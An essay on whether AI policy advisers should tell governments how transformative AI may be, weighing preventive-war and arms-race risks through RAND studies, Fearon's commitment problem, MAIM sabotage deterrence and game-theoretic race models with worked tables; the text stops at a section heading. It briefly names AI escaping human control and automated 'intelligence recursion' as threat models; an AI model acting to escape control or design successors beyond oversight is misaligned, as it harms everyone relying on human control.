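# Should policymakers be told how transformative advanced AI may be, if alarm could raise the risk of war?

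## The question and the argument for silence

Governments take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from think tanks, universities and the companies that build it. Many advisers expect AI to become far more capable, and some expect it to change the balance of power between states. A government that understands this possibility may prepare for it better, but its leaders may also conclude that they must outpace a rival, or attack it before it gets ahead. Advisers who take both outcomes seriously have to decide how much to tell policymakers.

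In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that people who work on AI policy are in a trap. They can tell policymakers in depth how powerful AI might change the world, or they can mostly avoid the subject and "hope that the powerful machines can create stability upon their arrival". Clark expected most people to call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he did not think that this reply settled the matter.

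Clark was responding to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND. A preventive attack is the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), an earlier RAND working paper on the same question, defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND's researchers concluded that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the front-runner's advantage to last. Clark inferred that future conflict over AI may depend on whether heads of government are "AGI-pilled",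 meaning convinced that the technology is as important as its developers think. He did not mention that the same researchers judged the probability of war low in absolute terms.

Clark leaned towards telling. A week later he published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), in which he said "our best shot at getting this right" was to tell far more people what AI developers worry about, and then listen to what those people say. He had the general public in mind more than heads of government, and he did not return to the subject of preventive attack. Anthropic has since put him in charge of the Anthropic Institute, whose stated goal is to tell the world what the company learns as it builds advanced systems. The company's list of open questions includes whom to tell if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively, with each generation helping to build a better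 one.

### An older worry

Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, had faced the same problem almost twelve years earlier. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he argued that governments would probably end up controlling AGI development, and that hostility between them would tempt each to skimp on safety to win. He therefore wanted donors to consider funding international cooperation. But he also warned in the abstract that "we may not want to popularize the arms-race consideration too openly", since publicity might speed up the race.

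A friend warned Tomasik that if governments heard about AI arms races, they might take the idea seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time to prepare. Tomasik supported this with a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 described a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They discussed whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. They agreed that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This was a single conversation in which nobody had to make a decision, but it shows soldiers responding to a danger common to all countries by thinking about competition between them.

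Tomasik's own "gut feeling" was that talking was not too risky. He wrote that the basic idea was already in popular films and would be hard to contain. He also argued that governments cannot verify limits on a technology they do not understand, and that if they thought about the problem decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. Military analysts rarely seemed to worry about discussing arms races in public, although Tomasik noted that he would not hear from those who did worry, because they would keep quiet. He thought a concrete account of an arms race makes a better case for cooperation than a general appeal to goodwill. His point about early warning has weakened the most, because it assumed that decades remained. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people now expect AGI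 within ten years.

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how a well-meant warning about AI might backfire. His Cold Takes essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* tells a story about a person who wants to convince a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it in haste could be dangerous for everyone. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the friend will not care about the danger without first accepting that. But the power is also easier to understand, and the friend accepts it, stops listening, and runs off to make sure that the right country builds the technology first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, but he did not identify them, so readers cannot check them. He worried most about national security officials, whom he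 thought preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He was tempted to give up on spreading such messages but decided against it.

Rendall and his co-authors state the trade-off most directly, though in passing. They expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superhuman AI to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency may lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control, but may also make preventive war less likely.

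### The terms of the debate

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be more capable than AGI, and writers disagree about how soon after AGI it would arrive. The difference matters to the argument for silence because a leader may accept that AI will soon match human workers without seeing that as a threat to the country's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the single term "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and other writers switch between "AGI" and "superintelligence" without saying so.

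A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by developing or adopting AGI before its rivals. It could be modest, such as a few years of faster growth or a temporary lead in cyber operations. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest define this strictly. The leading state must be able to get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. If a rival has nuclear weapons, the leading state must also reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. They say it is not at all clear that AI could provide such an advantage. They add that belief may matter more than the facts, since a government that perceives a severe enough threat may act on it whether or not the threat is technically possible.

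The idea that such knowledge could itself be dangerous has its own literature. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these hazards involve technical data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others involve only an idea, such as the thought that fission could power a bomb, which may be all the guidance a competent physicist needs.

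The hazard most relevant to AI advice is what Bostrom called an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. His example was experts whose discussions focus on defence against viruses, which shows an enemy which weapons look promising. Similarly, a president who has seen films about superhuman machines may not think about the subject until a trusted adviser treats it as a matter for military planning. Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can do but did not weigh them against its benefits, so calling a briefing an information hazard does not settle whether an adviser should give it.

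### Informing, alarming and advocating

Telling policymakers about AI can mean at least three things, which much of the debate treats as one. Informing them means giving a calibrated account, with a best estimate and the uncertainty around it. Alarming them means conveying urgency and threat. Advocating means urging a policy.

An adviser could use the same evidence to inform, alarm or advocate. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The adviser informs a minister by reporting this figure, adding that many estimates have shortened since, and explaining that sceptics expect procurement, production and integration into daily practice to slow the effects. The adviser alarms the minister by saying that whoever gets there first will rule the world and that time is running out. Asking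 the minister to fund a crash programme, or to open talks with the rival, is advocacy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advocated in 2024 when it recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI.

A single message often combines these acts. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of "a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His claim combines uncertainty ("might") with threat ("wonder weapon"). Clark, in his speech, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", said that he was deeply afraid, and called on the public to force AI companies to publish more data. Bostrom called the risk in the vivid part of such messages an evocation hazard, which arises when the manner of presentation triggers mental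 states that a dry account of the same content would not.

People can also advocate without informing. Tomasik suggested that, if open discussion of arms races proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation on other grounds and leave out the real reason. Karnofsky, by contrast, asked communicators to explain the problem in enough detail that listeners could defend a position in a long exchange. He feared that slogans about AI being "the biggest deal ever" would do more harm than good.

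Informing policymakers differs from alarming them in whether the speaker conveys the doubts along with the danger, though even a sober estimate of a grave danger will frighten some listeners. This distinction also matters for information hazards, which Bostrom limited to true information. A leader who attacks after hearing that AI will certainly give a rival decisive power has acted on a claim that nobody can justify. That harm comes from overstatement, and accuracy might prevent it. The harder case for an adviser is a leader who hears a fair account, including the doubts, and decides that even a modest chance of subjugation justifies force.

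### The six premises

Clark, Tomasik and Karnofsky were each tempted by silence, but none of them settled on it, so this section assembles the argument for it from their worries and from the research on war and racing. Silence here means that advisers withhold their view of how transformative AI may be. They would not have to lie, and they could still advise on narrower matters such as fraud, cybersecurity or jobs.

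1. Leaders who expect AI to cause a large, fast and lasting shift in power are likelier to attack a rival.
2. Leaders who expect such a shift are likelier to race, that is, to speed up development at some cost in safety for fear of coming second.
3. Telling leaders how transformative AI may be produces these beliefs and this conduct.
4. The harm that results outweighs the good that informed governments could do.
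5. Silence would keep the beliefs from forming.
6. Advisers may keep silent.

If all this is so, advisers should say little about the subject to the people who govern.

Premises 1 and 2 require only that the belief makes an attack or a race more likely than it would otherwise be, so premise 1 could be true even if the chance of war stayed small. Racing also depends on beliefs. In a separate report that models the race to AGI mathematically, RAND treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. A race can itself lead to war. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would hasten the automation of warfare, shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

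Premise 3 requires that what advisers say changes what leaders believe, and that those beliefs change what leaders do. Either step could fail, since a leader may remain unconvinced, or may be convinced but leave the matter to officials who change nothing. Karnofsky's story about the friend gives a reason to expect both steps to hold, because only the half of the message that favours racing survives.

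Premise 4 depends on a comparison of quantities that nobody has measured. The expected harm of informing policymakers is the added probability of war multiplied by the harm a war would do, plus the harm from a less careful race. Even a very small increase in the chance of a nuclear war would add greatly to this harm. The benefit is whatever informed governments could achieve, which may also include a lower chance of catastrophe, for instance if they agree on limits or prepare for AI that escapes control.

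Premise 5 is easy to confuse with premise 3. If an adviser's briefing convinces a president that AI will decide the balance of power, premise 3 is true in that case. Premise 5 is true only if the president would not have reached the same view anyway, from company executives, intelligence officers or the performance of the systems themselves. Premise 6 is a moral claim about whether a government's advisers may withhold a belief this important from it, so findings about the effects of silence cannot establish it by themselves.

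The argument needs at least one of the first two premises and all of premises 3 to 6. If expecting a power shift led neither to attacks nor to racing, the expectation would do no harm. If it led to only one of them, the argument could still hold, but premise 4 would be harder to meet because there would be less harm to outweigh the benefits. The other four premises are all necessary. If briefings do not change beliefs and conduct, advisers cause no harm by giving them. If informed governments do more good than harm, advisers should speak despite the risk. If leaders would form the beliefs anyway, silence gives up the benefits of good advice without preventing any harm. And if advisers have no right to withhold what they think, silence would be wrong even if it prevented harm.

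Each premise can also be stronger or weaker depending on whether it concerns alarming policymakers or giving them a calibrated account. Evidence that frightening language pushes leaders towards a race would support premise 3 for alarm, but an adviser could respond by speaking more carefully. Only evidence about calibrated accounts bears on whether advisers should say nothing.

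## How belief in a coming power shift can lead to preventive war

Premise 1 links belief in a coming power shift to attack. Political scientists worked out its logic with armies and nuclear programmes in mind, long before governments became interested in AGI.

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas it launches a preemptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to strike. Israel acted preventively when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, since Iraq had no nuclear bomb to use. A leader who fears an imminent attack can look for signs such as troops massing at a border, but one considering a preventive attack has to rely on a forecast of how strong the rival will become and what it will do with that strength. With AI, advisers could supply much of that forecast.

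AI may also blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect powerful states to see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The last months of a rival's AI project would then look like preparation for an attack, even if the rival had no plan to use force.

### The commitment problem

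War destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to the settlement they expect from a war instead of fighting it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who understand this still fight. One of his answers was that states hide their strength and have reasons to bluff, so they may disagree about who would win. Another was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

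Suppose the rising state offers to keep to today's terms forever. Even if the offer is sincere, the state will gain by demanding more once it is stronger, and no authority above the two states can enforce its promise. The declining state foresees this and may decide to fight while its chances are better. This can happen even when both governments are rational and judge each other correctly.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced the breakdown of bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can offer concessions now to make up for the demands it will make later, but it cannot concede more than what is in dispute. If even the largest possible concession would not make up for what its rival expects to lose, no bargain will prevent a war.

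In a simplified example, two rivals divide a prize worth 1 each year, which might stand for territory, trade and influence. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now, and with probability p2 if it fought next year, after the shift. The winner takes the whole prize from then on. War also lowers the declining state's payoff by c every year from then on, whoever wins. This year has weight 1 − d, and all later years together have weight d.

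Fighting now is worth p1 − c. If the declining state waits, the best it can hope for this year is that the rival hands over the whole prize, which is worth 1 − d. From next year the rival has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point. That is p2 − c, or nothing if fighting would be worth less than nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

(1 − d) + d × max(p2 − c, 0)

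With d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Cost of war (c) | Expected chance of winning later (p2) | Value of war now | Value of waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Wait |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Fight |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |

In the first two rows, the armies, the rival and the cost of war are the same, so the leader's expectation alone changes the choice from waiting to fighting. This illustrates premise 1, because an adviser who moved the leader from the first belief to the second would have caused a war. In the last two rows, the belief makes no difference because the cost of war, c, is too high. With these numbers, once c reaches 0.4, no expectation about the future makes fighting the better choice.

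The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05, as in the second row, but by 0.05 a year over nine years. War is then never the better choice, because each year the rival can concede enough to make up for the next year's decline. A leader could therefore believe that AI will eventually transform the balance of power and still have no reason to attack, as long as the change is gradual.

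The example is simplified. It treats force as a war that settles the dispute, but a strike on a few data centres might do less damage and only delay the rival. It assumes that the stronger state will press its advantage as far as it can. It also treats total loss as the worst possible outcome, with a value of zero, though some leaders may regard subjugation as worse than that.

### When the danger is greatest

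Burdette and Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They asked what would follow politically if rapid technical progress continued, without trying to settle whether it would. Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes from the final version:

1. the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
2. how well different preventive strategies would work;
3. what those strategies would cost;
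4. how far leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, whether as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

A briefing on how transformative AI may be bears mainly on the first variable. The other three are whether force would work, what losses it would bring and what the rival intends, and a leader could accept everything an adviser says about AI and still judge that all three weigh against an attack. The RAND researchers write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect a decisive shift in power, think it will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and think force can stop it without escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway.

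Preventive war requires all of these beliefs at once, so the study's low estimate of its probability is unsurprising. Burdette and Demelash based this estimate on three scenarios for how preventive pressure might lead to the use of force. They also found that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The worked example suggests one explanation for the second finding, which may seem odd because the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose a state already has AGI and would win a war with probability 0.9, but expects this to fall to 0.5 once its rival has AGI too. Even at c = 0.45, the cost at which the other leader always waited, war is worth 0.45 to this state and waiting is worth at most 0.145. It has more to lose and is strong enough to act, whereas a state that is behind has to attack a rival that can hit back at least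 as hard. If this is right, advisers in the leading country should worry about their own government as well as its rivals.

The working paper that Burdette and Demelash released in May 2025 uses different terms from the later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The working paper's abstract refers throughout to "preventive war", which it says is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The RAND abstract makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks" and describes the scenarios as cases of preventive military action. Both versions give a low estimate for war, but that estimate does not apply equally to every kind of attack, since a state might sabotage a data centre without provoking a military response.

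Some American analysts already discuss the case that RAND considers less likely. One is Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes told an online event that US agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. He was calling for preparation, and he does not speak for the government, but his argument moves from the importance of AGI to the possible need for force, as premise 1 predicts.

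### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which puts them in the lower half of the table unless AGI changes the cost of war. Fearon argued in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to stop nuclear states from being vulnerable to each other, so intensive arms racing or an early attack would be unwarranted. He meant the argument to cover superintelligence as well.

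To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps, many of them dependent on physical equipment, would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. He does not see how an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make itself harder to predict, for example by tossing a coin to choose among its plans.

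He doubts that a perfect missile shield is possible. Even if it were, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon also argues that explosive economic growth would not by itself allow one nuclear power to conquer another. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, size and strength could decide a conflict between major powers. Nuclear powers instead compete by running a risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may prevail. Nuclear war remains possible in such a contest, and a larger economy does not protect a country from it.

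He concedes that he does not know what could be done if AGI allowed one side to control the minds of chosen enemies. He also concedes that if AGI weakened a country's ability to retaliate, trying to restore that ability could be costly and dangerous, and he thinks panicked responses become more likely if AGI arrives soon. But he objects to debates in which people credit AGI with any power that the laws of physics allow. On that premise, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. This is a useful warning for advisers, because telling a leader that AGI has no limits gives that leader a reason to attack.

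A commentary published by Australia's Lowy Institute argues that mutual assured destruction no longer deters leaders who see the loss of sovereignty as worse than destruction. In the worked example, the leader waits when the cost of war is high because the worst outcome of waiting is worth zero. If subjugation is worth less than zero, even a very costly war may look better. No one knows how many leaders would choose war for this reason, and many governments have accepted defeat when the alternative was ruin.

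The more serious problem with Fearon's argument is that leaders may not believe it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the same volume, shares Patell and Guest's concern with perception. He writes that a disarming strike with AGI may be a fantasy, but fear that a rival is about to achieve one could still motivate an attack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in his chapter that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. Fearon's reasons for calm will therefore restrain leaders only if somebody explains them, which an adviser who stays silent about AGI cannot do. An adviser who describes AGI's power but omits its limits may do harm.

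### How uncertainty cuts both ways

A fair account of AI would leave a leader uncertain about its effects. This uncertainty could make an attack less likely, since the harm from war is immediate and the loss it would prevent is speculative. But a leader can think force is worthwhile without being sure that their country will decline.

Suppose the leader in the worked example sees some chance that p2 will fall to 0.05 and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.5. Fighting becomes the better choice once the chance of a collapse exceeds about 26% if war costs 0.2, or about 44% if war costs 0.3. If war costs 0.4 or more, fighting is not the better choice even if the collapse is certain. A calibrated estimate could therefore push a leader towards war in some circumstances. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the danger depends on how costly the leader thinks war would be, and an adviser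 can address that too.

Uncertainty about whether a state is arming can lead to preventive war. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled a rising state that can choose whether to arm. If its rival can see the decision and would rather fight than accept the resulting shift in power, the threat of attack deters the rising state from arming, and there is no war. If the rival cannot see the decision, the rising state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion, even if the rising state is not arming. However, if the rival would lose more from war than from the shift, it has no reason to attack even when it knows the rising state is arming.

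AI research seems closer to the hidden case. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show which model is training inside or how capable it is. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She thinks states have tools to manage this risk, and that a faster and more transparent race could even be safer because it would give governments a shared understanding. Brundage, in contrast, regards speed itself as a danger. On either view, governments could stay calm or miscalculate, depending on what they can observe.

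### Could a shared belief deter?

A rival view holds that belief in a coming power shift could prevent an attack if all the major powers shared that belief and knew that the others did. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would survive long enough to retaliate.

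Their reasoning starts from the commitment problem. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in their defence of the proposal that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system, so they would have reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

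Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could sabotage a rival's AI project. Advanced AI depends on data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, on companies with lax security, and on a fragile chip supply chain. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying equipment. If every government knows that its rivals would respond this way, none should try to dominate.

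To keep the threats under control, the proposal would have states discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation and allow some inspection of each other's projects. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors.

Critics doubt that this would deter anyone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that MAD has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, which AI development lacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* sets out conditions for successful deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and concludes that MAIM in its original form does not meet them. Better drafting alone would not solve the problem. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that reaching superintelligence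 a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. What matters is the size of the gap in capabilities, which can widen without crossing any obvious line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. But a vague threat would be harder to apply at the right time to AI research, because a company could begin automating its research without any visible event, while everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja better answer the worry that a recursion would finish before anyone could react. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, although this helps only if rivals learn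 when the recursion starts.

Another objection, made by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state that halts its programme loses roughly as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to escape one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage, or the threat of it, could still slow the racing state, make it spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. These effects would be real, but they fall short of the original promise that no power would dare to try.

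Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks that MAIM would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If they tried to rely on the threat anyway, each would watch the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, ready to act on ambiguous intelligence. He says that MAIM would give both sides a standing plan to strike first, reversing the logic of the Cold War, in which peace depended on neither side being able to profit from doing so.

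In reply to earlier versions of this criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war, they add, if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them. MAIM is meant to turn these pressures into a more orderly system of warnings and limited responses.

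In this defence, Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of premise 1. They agree that governments will consider force once they see superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and they even expect sabotage to become more acceptable under international norms as security experts grasp what is at stake. They disagree with the argument for silence over whether the threat of force will be enough to make its use unnecessary. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat is enough only if each side can see what the other is doing, so inspection matters more to MAIM than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. Until governments can inspect each other's projects, the same belief that is supposed to deter them could lead one of them to attack on a false alarm.

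Mazarr disputes the belief that a sudden power shift is coming. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce usable weapons and goods. No single moment would then give one country a chance of total dominance, or give its rivals a reason to go to war to prevent it. He favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. If Mazarr is right about the pace, briefing policymakers accurately and in detail would weaken the case for attack, much as a gradual shift removes it in the worked example.

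His forecast is open to dispute, since Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. He is reassuring about current attitudes, reporting that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. But he accepts that these attitudes could change. If either government came to expect a sudden and lasting advantage, it might act as MAIM predicts, even if the expectation was wrong.

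## How beliefs about AI's power and dangers affect an arms race

According to Premise 2, leaders who expect AI to shift the balance of power are more likely to race. In mathematical models of AI races, the effect of this expectation depends on what else leaders believe, especially about the dangers of rushing.

### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents a simple model in which two countries each choose to pursue AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. One of them then develops AGI.

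The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, the gain from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, c, which represents dangers such as AI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers. In the model, both governments perceive all these quantities the same way.

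Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. Accelerating therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table compares a perceived cost of 10 with one of 30.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
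|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster country, 26 for the slower | 54 for the faster country, 6 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the perceived cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 30, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, because 60 is more than 54. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate, because 30 is more than 6. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, which makes this a coordination game.

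Fear of disaster thus makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than 24/c, which is 80% when c is 30 and 40% when c is 60. The more dangerous haste seems, the less confident each government needs to be that the other will hold back.

### Messages about power and messages about danger

An adviser raises A − B by telling leaders that AI will decide the balance of power, and raises c by telling them that haste could bring disaster on every country. Leaders' beliefs about second place and the value of speed also matter, as these variations on the example show.

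| Change from the example with c = 10 | Gain from accelerating | Perceived cost | Can mutual restraint be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 10 | No |
| Haste seems more dangerous | 24 | 30 | Yes |
| Second place seems better (B = 70) | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Haste seems to help less (x = 0.4) | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| The prize (A = 220) and the danger both seem greater | 60 | 30 | No |

The last row is awkward for advisers because an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably also be valuable to whoever controlled it, so a warning may make both the danger and the prize seem greater. The third row is more encouraging. Accepting Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that came second could restrain a leader as much as a warning about disaster.

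A warning also has to link the danger to haste, because a leader who thinks AI will be equally dangerous at any pace has no reason to slow down. If a leader thinks that only the rival would be careless, they may conclude that coming second is even worse, which lowers B and strengthens the case for racing.

The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. Suppose the United States thinks the cost is 30 but China thinks it is 10. China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues leave such differences in perception for future work, but the result follows from their payoffs. A race can start if one government is convinced of AI's power, but warnings of danger can prevent one only if both governments believe them and each knows that the other does. This asymmetry counts in favour of premise 2. Abraham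 and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

Expectations about timing have a less obvious effect. In a second version of the model, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in each round. Let p be the chance that a round ends without AGI. Let C be what a country earns in such a round if both keep to the baseline pace, and F what it earns if it alone accelerates. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

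(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(C − F)

If c is 10 in the earlier example and careful development earns 2 more per round, restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI in each round is below 12.5%. In that case, a leader who learns that AGI is near has more reason to race. But if c is 30, the term in square brackets is negative, and restraint becomes easier as AGI gets nearer. News that AGI is close therefore gives leaders more reason to act on whichever view they already hold about whether the prize outweighs the danger.

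### Once a race has begun

In the RAND game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains 24 by doing the same, whether c is 10 or 30, because c is subtracted from its payoff even if it does not accelerate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds on this feature in a model of a race already under way, in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything. The possible catastrophe lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount, so it does not affect when they choose to deploy.

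Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for it. The region widens as the potential catastrophe grows, because players race with the same haste but can expect a loss in more cases. Tan expects the race to continue even after "warning shots", which are disasters that do not threaten human existence.

If Tan is right, warnings about shared danger will do little once governments are racing. But his result holds only if second place is worth almost nothing and waiting gives the follower no protection. He finds that the suicide region would disappear if the loser received enough of the prize, or if whoever deployed unsafe AI were liable for enough of the harm.

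The result also changes if a second racer adds to the danger, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but do not model. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 30 if one country races and by 60 if both do. A country whose rival is racing would then get 6 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it should hold back. Leaders who believe that racing would add to the danger can therefore have reason to hold back even when a rival is already racing.

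Danger can also restrain racing in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high, although keeping to a slower pace is harder when capabilities are hidden.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, models competition between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike each made the competition worse. In the model, however, cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous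 systems could create conditions for cooperation. These results fit the RAND race game, in which a larger prize encourages racing and a larger shared danger can discourage it.

### Knowing how close the rival is

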